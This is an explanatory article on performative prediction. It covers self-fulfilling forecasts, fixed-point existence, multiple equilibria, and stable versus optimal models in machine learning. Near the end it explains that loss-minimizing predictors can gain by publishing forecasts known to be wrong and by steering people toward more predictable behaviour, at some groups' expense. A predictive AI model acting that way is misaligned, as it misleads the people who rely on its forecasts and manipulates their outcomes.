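# When several forecasts would each come true: accurate prediction, multiple equilibria and welfare

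## Can a public forecast come true if people react to it?

Performativity is the causal influence of a prediction on the thing it predicts. People can read forecasts about themselves and change what they do, whereas publishing the date of an eclipse doesn't affect the eclipse. A forecast of a bank run can start one, and a forecast of heavy traffic can lead drivers to avoid the road. Economists have long asked whether anyone can forecast correctly under these conditions. Machine learning researchers have recently taken up the question too, because predictive software now influences the people whose behavior it predicts.

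The American toilet paper shortage of 1973 shows how a public forecast can come true because people react to it. Constituents of Harold Froehlich, a congressman from Wisconsin, were complaining about a shortage of pulp paper. On December 11, Froehlich issued a press release warning that the country might face a serious shortage of toilet paper, according to the Washington Examiner's *The toilet paper shortage that wasn’t*. Eight days later Johnny Carson, the leading late-night television host of the time, repeated the warning in his monologue. His writers had left out the word "potential", as CBS News reports in *Remembering the great toilet paper shortage of 1973*. People rushed to buy toilet paper and stores sold out, which caused a brief shortage, and the empty shelves reinforced the rumor, as the fact-checking site Snopes describes.

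Froehlich's warning was self-fulfilling because it helped bring about what it predicted. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a more everyday example: a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip, so it displays the clip prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. The paper's example of a self-negating forecast is a traffic service that reports a clear route, which then fills up as drivers switch to it. In *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026), a teacher warns a student that they will fail a test, and the student studies harder and passes. The warning was right about what would have happened without it, but it now looks wrong, and the teacher's next warning may be less convincing.

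When people react to a prediction, whether it comes true is no longer a reliable test of the theory behind it. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that a false prediction can be self-fulfilling and so seem confirmed, while a sound one can be self-defeating and so seem refuted. Palacio-Vera attributes the direction of the effect to whether people want to do the same as others. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run, while "hermits" do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a jam.

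The effect can also be weak. Prediction markets, where traders bet on events and the price serves as a public probability, are a good place to look for it because the price is so visible. Nechepurenko (2026) argues from earlier research in *Price as Focal Point* that these prices influence donors, party officials and journalists far more than ordinary voters, and only under certain conditions, such as when a price move lasts. A forecast can also be influential without being accurate. In the 2024 US election cycle, the most visible of these markets was also the least accurate.

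The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani introduced the distinction between private and public predictions. A private prediction, such as a number in a sealed envelope, cannot affect events, so it only has to match what would have happened anyway. People can learn of a public prediction and respond to it, so it has to match what happens after they have read it. For a long time it was unclear whether any prediction could do this.

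### Morgenstern's argument

Oskar Morgenstern, the Austrian economist who later founded game theory with the mathematician John von Neumann, thought that no public forecast could come true if people reacted to it. He argued this in his 1928 book *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting"), which grew out of a research stay at Harvard. At the time, the Harvard Economic Service was trying to forecast the economy from regular patterns in past data.

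Leonard (2010), in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory*, distinguishes several arguments in Morgenstern's book. Morgenstern held that economic samples are too small and too mixed for statistical induction, and that the underlying processes are too irregular for prediction and yield only loose laws. He also argued that even if a forecaster overcame both problems, consumers would form expectations from the forecast, act on them, and so make it false. Friedman (2014), in *Fortune Tellers*, quotes him as writing that a widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure." Better data or theory might ease the first two problems, but the third is an objection in principle.

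Morgenstern argued that a forecaster who tried to allow for people's reaction would have to keep adjusting the forecast forever, because people would react to each adjusted version. He compared this to the chase between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, two equally clever men who each try to guess what the other will do, knowing that the other is guessing too. He thought the problem could only get worse with more than two people.

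The regress shows only that a forecaster who keeps correcting the last mistake may never catch up with the public, not that every possible forecast would turn out wrong. To show that, Morgenstern would have had to rule out any number that, once published, leads people to behave exactly as forecast.

### The reply of 1954

Grunberg and Modigliani used a model of market prices to look for a public forecast that would come true after people reacted to it. In the same year, the social scientist Herbert Simon looked for one in elections, using the same method and reaching the same answer. A published poll can draw voters toward the leader (a bandwagon effect) or toward the candidate who is behind (an underdog effect).

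Write p for the published forecast, a number between 0 and 1. It might be a candidate's share of the vote or the probability of some event. The response function R is the rule that gives the outcome, or its probability, following the publication of p. If people ignore the forecast, R is flat: the same outcome follows whatever the forecaster publishes. If they imitate it, R rises with p, and if they work against it, R falls. A self-consistent forecast is a p for which

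R(p) = p,

so that it is correct after people have reacted to it. Mathematicians call such a p a fixed point of R. Where p is a probability, "correct" means that the event happens with the stated frequency: a self-consistent forecast of 0.4, published on many similar occasions, precedes the event on 40% of them.

The theorem is that a self-consistent forecast exists whenever R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome leap. The proof needs only the intermediate value theorem from calculus. Consider the gap between outcome and forecast,

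g(p) = R(p) − p.

At p = 0 the gap is R(0), which is at least 0 because no outcome lies below 0. At p = 1 the gap is R(1) − 1, which is at most 0 because no outcome lies above 1. If R is continuous, so is g, and a continuous function that starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero must equal zero at some point p\*, where R(p\*) = p\*.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain Simon's version with a drawing. A square has the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, and its diagonal marks the points where the two are equal. Any line drawn from the left edge to the right edge without lifting the pencil or leaving the square must touch the diagonal, and at that point the forecast comes true. For forecasts made of several numbers, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed point theorem, a deeper result in topology that the 1954 papers used.

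An easy case shows how the numbers work. A local newspaper publishes the probability that a shop will sell out of some product this week, and readers respond by buying a little more when the figure is higher. Let

R(p) = 0.3 + 0.2p.

If the paper publishes a forecast of 0%, the chance of a sell-out is 30%, and every ten points on the forecast add two points to that chance. A forecast of 30% is then too low, because publishing it raises the chance to 36%. A forecast of 80% is far too high, because it raises the chance only to 46%. A forecast p is accurate when it equals the chance it produces, so p = 0.3 + 0.2p, and the only solution is p = 0.375. If the paper publishes 37.5%, the forecast will therefore be accurate even though readers react to it.

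The endless regress is harmless in this example. An editor who starts at 0.3 and keeps replacing the forecast with the outcome it produced will publish 0.36, then 0.372, then 0.3744, and get ever closer to 0.375. The theorem does not depend on this sort of convergence. The philosopher Roger Buck concluded that it did, and Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that he had misunderstood the nature of their result.

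An exaggerated version of Levmore's student shows the difference. When the teacher announces a probability p of failing, the actual probability becomes R(p) = 1 − p. If the teacher announces 0.9, the student studies so much that the risk falls to 0.1. If the teacher then corrects the forecast to 0.1, the student relaxes and the risk rises back to 0.9. Morgenstern was right that such corrections can go on forever, but wrong to infer that no forecast could come true. A forecast of 0.5 is self-consistent, and a teacher who knows how the student responds can find it by solving p = 1 − p and announce it the first time.

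### What the theorem leaves open

The 1954 result answers only one of Morgenstern's complaints. Grunberg and Modigliani assumed that the forecaster could already make a correct private prediction, and concluded that the main difficulties of predicting social events are those of private prediction. Poor data and irregular processes are difficulties of that kind.

The forecaster also has to know R, which Palacio-Vera regards as a severe demand because R in the price model depends on how far suppliers believe the forecast, and each degree of belief yields a different self-consistent forecast. In the newspaper example, if readers come to trust the paper half as much, so that R(p) = 0.3 + 0.1p, the self-consistent forecast falls to one third, and an editor who still publishes 0.375 will see sell-outs about 34% of the time. A correct public forecast may therefore exist even if no forecaster ever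 finds it.

That objection is now somewhat weaker. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, notes that the papers of the 1950s proved that an accurate forecast exists but gave no efficient way to find one. The paper provides an algorithm that learns from forecasts and the outcomes that follow them, without knowing the response function in advance, and arrives at predictions that match the outcomes on average. Because the algorithm needs many observations, Palacio-Vera's worry remains serious for a single election or for a public whose trust is shifting.

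Continuity is also an assumption. It is often reasonable for a large crowd whose members have different tipping points, because a slightly higher forecast changes the behaviour of only a few of them. It is much less reasonable for Moriarty, or for a crowd whose members all switch at the same published figure. Where R jumps, there may be no self-consistent forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) treats the general case, in which the forecast is a whole probability distribution, and some causal set-ups admit no correct forecast there either. Richer economic models can have a similar problem. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied Grunberg and Modigliani's question in a model of a whole exchange economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not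 exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

When the theorem applies, it guarantees at least one self-consistent forecast, but there may be more. The newspaper's response line crosses the diagonal only once because its slope is gentle, but a curve that rises steeply enough can cross it several times.

The proof also does not show whether the outcome is good for the people living through it. It compares R(p) with p, and the distance between them determines only how accurate the forecast is. Welfare is how well off people are in the outcome, measured by their own payoffs and not by the quality of the forecast. If W(y) is the welfare in outcome y, then publishing p produces welfare W(R(p)), so the forecast affects welfare only through the outcome it causes.

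An inaccurate forecast can do more good than an accurate one. For the student above, the accurate announcement is 0.5, which leaves an even chance of failing. An announcement of 0.9 turns out to be far too high, because it cuts the risk to 0.1, but it does more good if we count only whether the student passes and ignore the lost evenings. The benefit may not last, because a teacher who gives false warnings loses the trust that made them work. Levmore adds that students who get no warning may then lose out as well.

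A forecast that comes true because people act on it can be helpful or harmful. Moore's Law, the projection that chips would keep improving along a steady curve, began as an observation and became a shared plan that helped the semiconductor industry coordinate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes Gordon Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every firm knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the curve. Froehlich's warning also came true because people acted on what they expected others to do, but the result was empty shelves.

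## When can more than one forecast come true?

More than one forecast can come true only if people react strongly enough to the forecast. The slope of R is how many points the outcome moves for each point added to the forecast. It was 0.2 in the newspaper example. Ciccone and Costain (2004) use this slope as their measure of feedback in *On payoff heterogeneity in games with strategic complementarities*.

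Suppose that forecasts of 20% and 70% would each come true. Raising the forecast from 20% to 70% then raises the outcome by 50 points too, so the average slope of R between them is 1. The same is true of any two self-consistent forecasts. If R is differentiable, meaning that it has a definite slope at every point, and that slope is always below 1, there can't be more than one self-consistent forecast. A differentiable R is also continuous, which guarantees at least one, so there is exactly one.

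Strong performativity means that a small change in the forecast can move the outcome by more than that change, so R has a slope above 1 somewhere. Two forecasts can both be self-consistent only under strong performativity, except in the borderline case where R runs along the diagonal from one to the other and every forecast in between also comes true.

The number of self-consistent forecasts depends on the direction of people's reaction as well as its size. If a higher forecast always lowers the outcome, the slope is negative everywhere, and so below 1, which means that only one forecast is self-consistent, however strongly people react. For example, drivers who avoid a road because of a traffic forecast can make that forecast badly wrong, but there is still only one forecast that would be accurate if published.

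A straight-line response also has a single crossing, unless it lies along the diagonal. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) uses such a line to model an event whose probability drifts toward the forecast:

R(p) = αp + (1 − α)q.

Here q is the probability without any forecast, and α, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the drift. Even at α = 0.99, when the outcome follows the forecast almost completely, the only self-consistent forecast is q. At α = 1, every forecast comes true. Because probabilities stay between 0% and 100%, the response can't rise by more than 100 points over the whole range, so if it is steeper than the diagonal in one place, it has to be flatter in another. The response therefore has to be curved to cross the diagonal at several separate points.

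### Stable and unstable forecasts

Each time the newspaper editor corrected the forecast, the error shrank to a fifth of its previous size, because the slope was 0.2. Near any self-consistent forecast, a correction multiplies the error by roughly the slope at that forecast.

A self-consistent forecast is stable if repeated correction leads back to it from nearby, which happens when the slope there is between −1 and 1. If the slope is above 1 or below −1, repeated correction leads away from the forecast, so it is unstable. An unstable forecast is still accurate if the forecaster publishes exactly that number. The basin of attraction of an outcome is the set of starting forecasts from which repeated correction leads to it. In the newspaper example, all forecasts from 0 to 1 are in the basin of 0.375.

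A falling response can be unstable even though it has only one crossing. Suppose a traffic service forecasts the share of drivers who will take a bridge, and the actual share falls from 90% to 10%, with a slope of −4, as the forecast rises from 40% to 60%. The only accurate forecast is 50%. If the service publishes 49%, the actual share is 54%. If it then corrects its forecast to match the latest share each time, publishing 54% leads to 34%, publishing 34% leads to 90%, and the forecasts then alternate between 90% and 10%.

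*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) describes a response as dampening the influence of a prediction when a change in the forecast always moves the outcome by a smaller amount, in either direction. This condition is stricter than a slope below 1, because it also rules out the bridge example. It guarantees that there is exactly one self-consistent forecast and that repeatedly correcting the forecast leads to it.

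If R is differentiable, there is always another self-consistent forecast between any two stable ones. The response curve crosses the diagonal from above to below at a stable forecast, because its slope there is less than 1. The curve is therefore below the diagonal just after the lower stable forecast and above it just before the upper one. It must cross upward somewhere in between, with a slope of at least 1 at that crossing.

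A slope above 1 at a crossing is also enough to show that there are others. Just to the right of that crossing, the curve is above the diagonal, so it must meet the diagonal again to finish inside the square. The same reasoning on the left gives a third crossing. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, drew the same diagram for an economy in which people may work harder when others do, with the effort each person expects from the others in place of the forecast. The crossings are Nash equilibria, sets of choices in which no one can gain by changing only their own choice.

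A slope above 1 somewhere else on the curve proves nothing. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* also has a model of what it calls reversion, in which extreme forecasts make an event less predictable. When a candidate looks nearly certain to win, for example, some supporters may stay at home. If the chance of winning would be 90% without a forecast's influence, the formula becomes

R(p) = 0.9 − 1.6(p − 0.5)².

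This curve has a slope of 1.6 at p = 0, well above the threshold, but the only self-consistent forecast is about 0.78 because the curve is far above the diagonal where it is steep.

Feedback amplifies outside changes even when it is too weak for more than one forecast to come true. If an outside event raises the newspaper's baseline chance of a sell-out from 30% to 31%, the self-consistent forecast rises by 1.25 points, because each increase in the forecast causes a little more buying. The ratio of the two changes, which Cooper and John call a multiplier, equals 1/(1 − slope). At a slope of 0.9, one point of outside change moves the forecast by ten points, so a public close to the threshold can look erratic even though only one forecast would come true.

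### Where steep responses come from

A response can be steep because many people change their minds at about the same point, even if none of them cares much about the forecast. For example, a town might have 20% of households that will stock up on a product whatever happens, 20% that never will, and 60% that will if the newspaper forecasts enough buyers. Households in this last group can differ in how many buyers are enough.

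If the tipping points are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, then R(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, and the only forecast that would come true is that 50% will buy. If instead the same households have tipping points spread evenly between 40% and 60%, the forecast still influences just as many households, but forecasts of 20%, 50% and 80% would all come true. As the forecast rises from 40% to 60%, the share who buy now rises by 60 percentage points, a slope of 3.

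Ciccone and Costain call this a composition effect. They show that for yes-or-no choices, the upper limit on feedback is lower when people's tipping points are more spread out. They found no such rule where people choose how much to do, such as how many hours to work. Differences between people can then strengthen or weaken the feedback, so a varied public does not always rule out multiple outcomes.

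If all of the 60% have a tipping point of exactly 50%, the response jumps from 20% buyers for any forecast below 50% to 80% for any forecast of 50% or more. Forecasts of 20% and 80% are both self-consistent, with none in between. The slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, which is why the slope test requires R to be differentiable. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps are common when decision-makers act on whether a prediction passes a cut-off.

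### Social influence

The economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf represent the strength of social influence by a number, J, in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions* (Brock and Durlauf, 2001). In their model, people choose between two actions, coded +1 and −1, and want to conform to what others do. The average choice, m, is 0 when people split evenly and 1 when everyone chooses +1. A person who expects the average to be m gains Jm from choosing +1 and loses Jm from choosing −1. Choices also depend on private tastes, which vary at random.

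With the logistic distribution of tastes that economists commonly use, the probability of choosing +1 is

e^(Jm) / (e^(Jm) + e^(−Jm)).

The average choice is this probability minus the probability of choosing −1, which works out as tanh(Jm). The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises through zero and levels off at −1 and 1. If people believe a published forecast of m, it comes true when

m = tanh(Jm).

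The forecast here runs from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1, but the same slope test applies. The curve is steepest at m = 0, where its slope is J. If J is below 1, the slope is below 1 everywhere, so an even split is the only self-consistent forecast. If J equals 1, the slope reaches 1 only at m = 0, and the even split is still the only solution. If J is above 1, the even split is still a solution but is unstable, and there are two stable solutions, one on either side of it.

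| Strength of influence J | Self-consistent averages m | Share choosing the more popular action in the outer solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0 | none exist |
| 1.01 | 0 and about ±0.17 | 59% |
| 1.1 | 0 and about ±0.50 | 75% |
| 1.5 | 0 and about ±0.86 | 93% |

The outer solutions start at zero and move apart quickly. Just above the threshold they are at about ±√(3(J − 1)), so raising J just 1% above the threshold turns an even split into 59 to 41. Mathematicians call this a pitchfork bifurcation, after the shape of the graph.

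At J = 1.5 the slope is 1.5 at the even split and about 0.39 at the outer solutions. If a forecaster publishes 0.1, the average turns out to be 0.15, and successive corrections lead to 0.22, 0.32, 0.44 and eventually 0.86. Starting from −0.1, the same corrections end at −0.86. People's tastes favor neither action, so the sign of the first forecast alone determines which one prevails.

If tastes favor one action, influence has to be stronger to produce several outcomes. Adding a constant h to the equation to represent this preference gives m = tanh(h + Jm). With J still at 1.5 and h = 0.2, people would split about 60 to 40 if they ignored each other, and three forecasts can still come true. With h = 0.3, the split would be about 65 to 35, and only one can, at m of about 0.94. The curve is as steep as before, but it has shifted up so far that the two lower crossings have merged and vanished.

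Other models of opinion also have several solutions only under certain conditions. *Modeling Public Opinion Dynamics* (2025), which studies how people fall silent when they think they are in the minority, finds three solutions only if the curve is steep enough and its position falls within a certain interval. In *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment* (2026), three solutions exist only for an intermediate range of social pressure. As usual, the slope in that model is between 0 and 1 at the outer solutions and above 1 at the middle one.

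*Empirical validation of the polarization transition in a double-random field model* (2025) applies a version of the tanh equation to elections in which two groups of voters follow rival campaigns. The campaigns push the groups in opposite directions, so each group's response is steepest at a different average. With two equal groups and equally strong campaigns, the combined response at an even split is therefore flatter than J alone would make it. All of these models assume the form of the response, and measuring J in a real public is much harder than solving for m.

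### The startup forecast

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives an example with three self-consistent forecasts that is not symmetrical. A founder asks an AI system how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors read the answer too, and it affects how hard everyone works and how much money comes in. If the system announces p, the chance of success becomes

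R(p) = p + (p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(−25p/12 − 25/36).

Everything after the first p is the gap between outcome and forecast. This gap is zero when p is 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, so announcing any of these makes it true. The last factor is negative for every probability, so it adds no fourth value. Heitzig chose the formula to produce these three values and did not estimate it from real startups.

The slope is about 0.49 at 0.1, 1.17 at 0.8 and 0.79 at 0.9. The low and high forecasts are therefore stable and the one at 0.8 is unstable. The sign of the gap shows where corrections lead from everywhere else:

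- Below 0.1 the outcome is higher than the forecast, so corrections go up toward 0.1.
- Between 0.1 and 0.8 the outcome is lower than the forecast, so corrections go down toward 0.1.
- Between 0.8 and 0.9 the outcome is higher again, and corrections go up toward 0.9.
- Above 0.9 the outcome is lower, and corrections come down toward 0.9.

The curve always rises, so a forecast on either side of 0.8 produces an outcome on the same side, and repeated corrections cannot cross 0.8. The basin of 0.1 is therefore every forecast below 0.8, and the basin of 0.9 is every forecast above it. Four fifths of possible starting forecasts lead to 0.1, where the startup will probably fail.

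Forecasts that start near the boundary move away from it slowly at first. A forecast of 0.78 produces an outcome of 0.776, so it looks excellent, but ten corrections lower it to 0.65 and twenty lower it to 0.11. Starting from 0.82, twenty corrections lead to 0.89. Heitzig sets the chance of success without an informative answer at 0.4, which is in the lower basin. A system that starts there and keeps correcting itself will announce 0.31, 0.23, 0.17 and so on down to 0.1.

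The influence in this example is fairly mild. The curve's slope is at most about 1.33, and no forecast would miss the resulting probability by more than about nine points. A founder who checked the forecast once would have little reason to suspect that both 10% and 90% could have come true. Heitzig worries that a predictor has to pick one of the three forecasts that would come true, and the paper proposes that it report a set of values instead.

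### Several forecasts at once

When several forecasters influence each other's outcomes, the slopes have to be considered together. Suppose a 1-point increase in forecaster A's forecast moves B's outcome by 2 points, and a 1-point increase in B's forecast moves A's outcome by 0.3 points. Although the first effect is well above 1, a change that starts with A returns to A at 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 of its original size and dies out after a few rounds.

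Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, put all such effects into a table, or matrix, and calculate its spectral radius, the factor by which feedback grows or shrinks per round in the long run. In the example it is the square root of 0.6, about 0.77. They prove that predictive models that keep learning from data they jointly influence have a single equilibrium if the spectral radius is below 1. Above 1 there is no such guarantee. In their survey, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a similar uniqueness theorem for a single trained model.

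Crossing the threshold can also make a self-consistent answer harder to find. When the forecast is a single number, a forecaster who knows a continuous R can start at 50%, move to the upper half of the range if the outcome is higher than the forecast or the lower half if it is lower, and repeat. Ten steps locate a self-consistent forecast to within a tenth of a percentage point. For models with many parameters, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that the task can become as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game once its measure of influence is even slightly above 1. Computer scientists doubt that any fast general method for that problem exists. The paper's measure ignores the direction of influence, so it counts strongly self-negating predictions as well as self-fulfilling ones.

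## What is a performatively stable predictor, and is it the best one?

Most predictive software makes a separate prediction for each person, unlike a newspaper editor, who publishes one number for everyone. A bank's model, for example, takes an applicant's income and debts and returns a probability of default. If the bank charges high-risk applicants more interest, it makes them more likely to default. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues asked when a trained model's predictions still hold after people have reacted to them. Their paper founded the field that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner later surveyed.

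A model's parameters, written θ, are the numbers that determine how it turns a person's features into a prediction. Training the model means choosing θ. A single published forecast p is the simplest case, with one parameter and no features.

The distribution map D takes a model and gives the distribution of the data that results from deploying it. If the bank deploys θ, D(θ) describes the applicants and repayments it will see afterwards. D extends the response function R to cover features as well as outcomes, since applicants may, for example, close a credit card to get a better rating. For a single yes-or-no forecast p, D(p) assigns probability R(p) to "yes".

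The framework doesn't depend on why people react, but its basic form assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before. This assumption would fail if, for example, students stopped trusting a teacher's warnings because earlier ones were false.

### Stable and optimal models

A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ does on a single case z. With squared loss, a forecast of 0.4 costs (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36 if the event happens and 0.4² = 0.16 if it doesn't. The risk of a model is its expected loss on cases drawn from some distribution Q:

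Risk(θ, Q) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from Q.

Ordinary machine learning treats Q as fixed. Here it depends on the model, so the relevant quantity is the performative risk, a model's expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

A model θ\* is performatively stable if no alternative beats it on the data which θ\* itself brings about:

Risk(θ\*, D(θ\*)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ\*)) for every available θ.

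It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all available models:

Risk(θ\*, D(θ\*)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ)) for every available θ.

Stability and optimality differ only in the data used to evaluate each alternative to θ\*. Stability uses the data that θ\* produced, whereas optimality uses the data that the alternative itself would have produced.

Retraining means repeatedly fitting a model to the data produced under the previous model and deploying the result. A model is performatively stable if retraining leaves it unchanged. This is a weaker condition than the previous section's stability under correction, which also requires that repeated corrections bring nearby forecasts back to the stable one. With squared loss, all three of Heitzig's startup forecasts (10%, 80% and 90%) are performatively stable, even though corrections move a forecast further from 80% if it starts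 even slightly off.

A bank can test whether its deployed model is stable by fitting the best model to the data it already has and checking whether that model does better. Testing whether the deployed model is optimal is much harder. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that this requires comparing how every model performs on the data its own deployment would produce, and the bank has never seen most of that data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

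Anagnostides and colleagues match stable models to Nash equilibria in game theory, because the forecaster cannot gain by switching models while the data stay fixed. They match optimal models to Stackelberg equilibria, in which one player moves first and anticipates the other's response.

### When there is exactly one stable model

Perdomo and colleagues proved that there is exactly one stable model if people's reaction is weak enough compared with two properties of the loss. The theorem uses three numbers:

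- The sensitivity ε limits how much the data can change. Moving the parameters by a distance of 1 changes the data by at most ε, in earth mover's distance, which is the share of cases that have to move multiplied by how far they move. In the newspaper example, ε is the slope of R, 0.2.
- The loss is γ-strongly convex if it curves upward in θ at least as steeply as the parabola γθ²/2. This rules out flat valleys, where very different models fit almost equally well and a small change in the data could move the best fit a long way.
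- The loss is β-smooth if moving a case by a distance of 1 changes the loss's gradient, meaning its slope with respect to the parameters, by at most β. This limits how hard any change in the data can pull on the fit.

If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one performatively stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point.

To see why, take two models a distance d apart and retrain each on its own data.

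1. The two sets of data differ by at most εd.
2. For any given θ, the gradient of the expected loss therefore differs by at most βεd between them.
3. At the best fit to the second set, the gradient on that set is zero, so on the first set it is at most βεd.
4. Because of strong convexity, the gradient grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from the best fit. The two best fits are therefore at most (εβ/γ)d apart.

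(Step 3 assumes that the best fit isn't at the edge of the permitted range, but the same bound holds there too.)

Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, there can't be two stable models, because retraining would have to leave both unchanged and also bring them closer together. Successive models also get closer together at least this fast, so retraining converges, and it can only converge to a stable model. With a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to the stable model to less than a thousandth of its initial size.

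For a single forecast and squared loss, γ equals β and the best fit to the data is R(p), so the theorem reduces to the previous section's dampening condition that the outcome always moves less than the forecast does. In general, the threshold also depends on the loss. A developer can raise γ by penalizing large parameters (regularization), but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this may eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

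### What is lost beyond the threshold

Once ε reaches γ/β, the theorem no longer guarantees that a stable model exists, that there is only one, or that retraining converges. This doesn't mean that there are several stable models. In a counterexample from Perdomo and colleagues, a forecaster with squared loss can publish any number θ, and the outcome is 1 + εθ. If ε is 1, the outcome is always one more than the forecast, so no forecast is stable. If ε is 2, only θ = −1 is stable, and retraining moves any other forecast further away from it.

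Restricting the available models can create additional stable models. If θ must lie between −10 and 10 and ε is still 2, then −10 and 10 are stable as well. A forecast of 10 produces an outcome of 21, and the closest permitted forecast to 21 is 10. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model always exists when the range of parameters is closed and bounded, the loss is convex and continuous, and the sensitivity is finite.

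Finite sensitivity rules out jumps in how outcomes respond to forecasts. Suppose an event never happens after a forecast of 50% or more and always happens after a lower one. No forecast is stable, but 50% is optimal, with a loss of 0.25, because every other forecast is further from the outcome it causes. Public schools in Wisconsin provide a real example. They give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* cites evidence that the graduation rate jumps at the cutoff. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) call the theorem's restrictions on influence "necessary in theory, yet patently false in practice."

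Farina and Perdomo's solution is to let the forecaster choose at random between several models. They prove that if the loss is convex, some mixture of models is as close to stable as required, even when the response jumps. In the example with the jump at 50%, the forecaster could toss a coin each time and publish either 50% or 49.9%. The event would then happen half the time. The best single forecast for the pooled data is 50%, with a loss of 0.25. The mixture's loss is 0.2505, so it is nearly stable, but each forecast is still about 50 percentage points away from the outcome that follows it.

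Strong influence doesn't always prevent convergence either. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves that suitably regularized retraining can converge if part of the outcome, such as a product's intrinsic quality, doesn't depend on the model. In other settings, the starting point can matter. In Dong and Ratliff's hiring model, from *Which Echo Chamber?*, a company's initial workforce influences who applies later.

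### Why the accurate forecast may not be optimal

Even below the threshold, the stable forecast may not have the lowest loss. In the newspaper example, where R(p) = 0.3 + 0.2p, the performative risk under squared loss is

PR(p) = R(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − R(p))p² = 0.3 − 0.4p + 0.6p².

This is lowest at p = 1/3, not at the self-consistent forecast of 0.375.

| Forecast | Frequency of sell-outs it produces | Loss on the data produced by 0.375 | Loss on its own data |
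|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 (stable) | 0.375 | 0.2344 | 0.2344 |
| 1/3 (optimal) | 0.367 | 0.2361 | 0.2333 |

The optimal forecast is wrong by about three points and still has a slightly lower loss. To see how, rewrite the performative risk as

PR(p) = R(p)(1 − R(p)) + (R(p) − p)².

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the true frequency, and it is greatest when the event has a 50% chance. The second is the squared difference between the forecast and the true frequency. Lowering the forecast from 0.375 makes sell-outs a little rarer and so easier to predict. If the change is small enough, the first term falls by more than the second rises.

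By the same reasoning, for any differentiable R, a self-consistent forecast strictly between 0 and 1 can be optimal under squared loss only if R is flat there or the forecast is exactly 50%. In the newspaper example, the difference is only about 0.001, which would be hard to detect. Its direction matters more than its size, because minimizing the loss gives the newspaper a reason to publish a number it knows is wrong.

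### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk into two parts to show how a model can achieve a low loss. If φ is the model now in use and θ a possible replacement, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first part is the replacement's loss on the current data. Reducing it is learning, the usual aim of machine learning. The part in brackets is how much that loss changes when people react to the replacement and the data shift. Reducing that part is steering, which means moving people toward behavior that is easier to predict or that lowers the loss for some other reason.

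If the newspaper replaces its forecast of 0.375 with 1/3, its loss on the current data rises by 0.0017. The reaction to the new forecast then lowers the loss by 0.0028, which more than offsets the rise. Someone who only had data collected under the 0.375 forecast would have rejected 1/3, even though it scores better once people react to it.

Steering can also widen the gaps between groups. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which a model predicts an outcome for two groups, and each group's outcome moves toward its prediction. Suppose the groups are equally large and their chances of success would be 70% and 30% if the model predicted 50% for both. Suppose also that each percentage point added to a group's prediction raises its chance of success by 0.2 points.

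The stable model predicts 75% and 25%, and both come true. The optimal model under squared loss predicts about 83% and 17%, and the actual rates become about 77% and 23%. Its predictions are further from the actual rates, but its loss is lower (0.1833 rather than 0.1875) because each group's results have become more predictable. The weaker group succeeds less often than under the stable model, and the loss doesn't penalize this.

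### A stable model can have the highest loss

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, proved that the only stable model can have the highest performative risk of all. In their example, deploying θ always produces the data point z = εθ, and the loss is

ℓ(z; θ) = −βθz + (γ/2)θ².

The best fit to a given z is βz/γ, so retraining replaces θ with (εβ/γ)θ. Unless ε equals γ/β exactly, the only stable model is θ = 0. Substituting z = εθ into the loss gives the performative risk:

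PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)θ².

If ε is above γ/(2β), the bracket is negative and θ = 0 has the highest performative risk. If ε is also below γ/β, all the conditions of the uniqueness theorem hold, so retraining reliably leads to the worst model.

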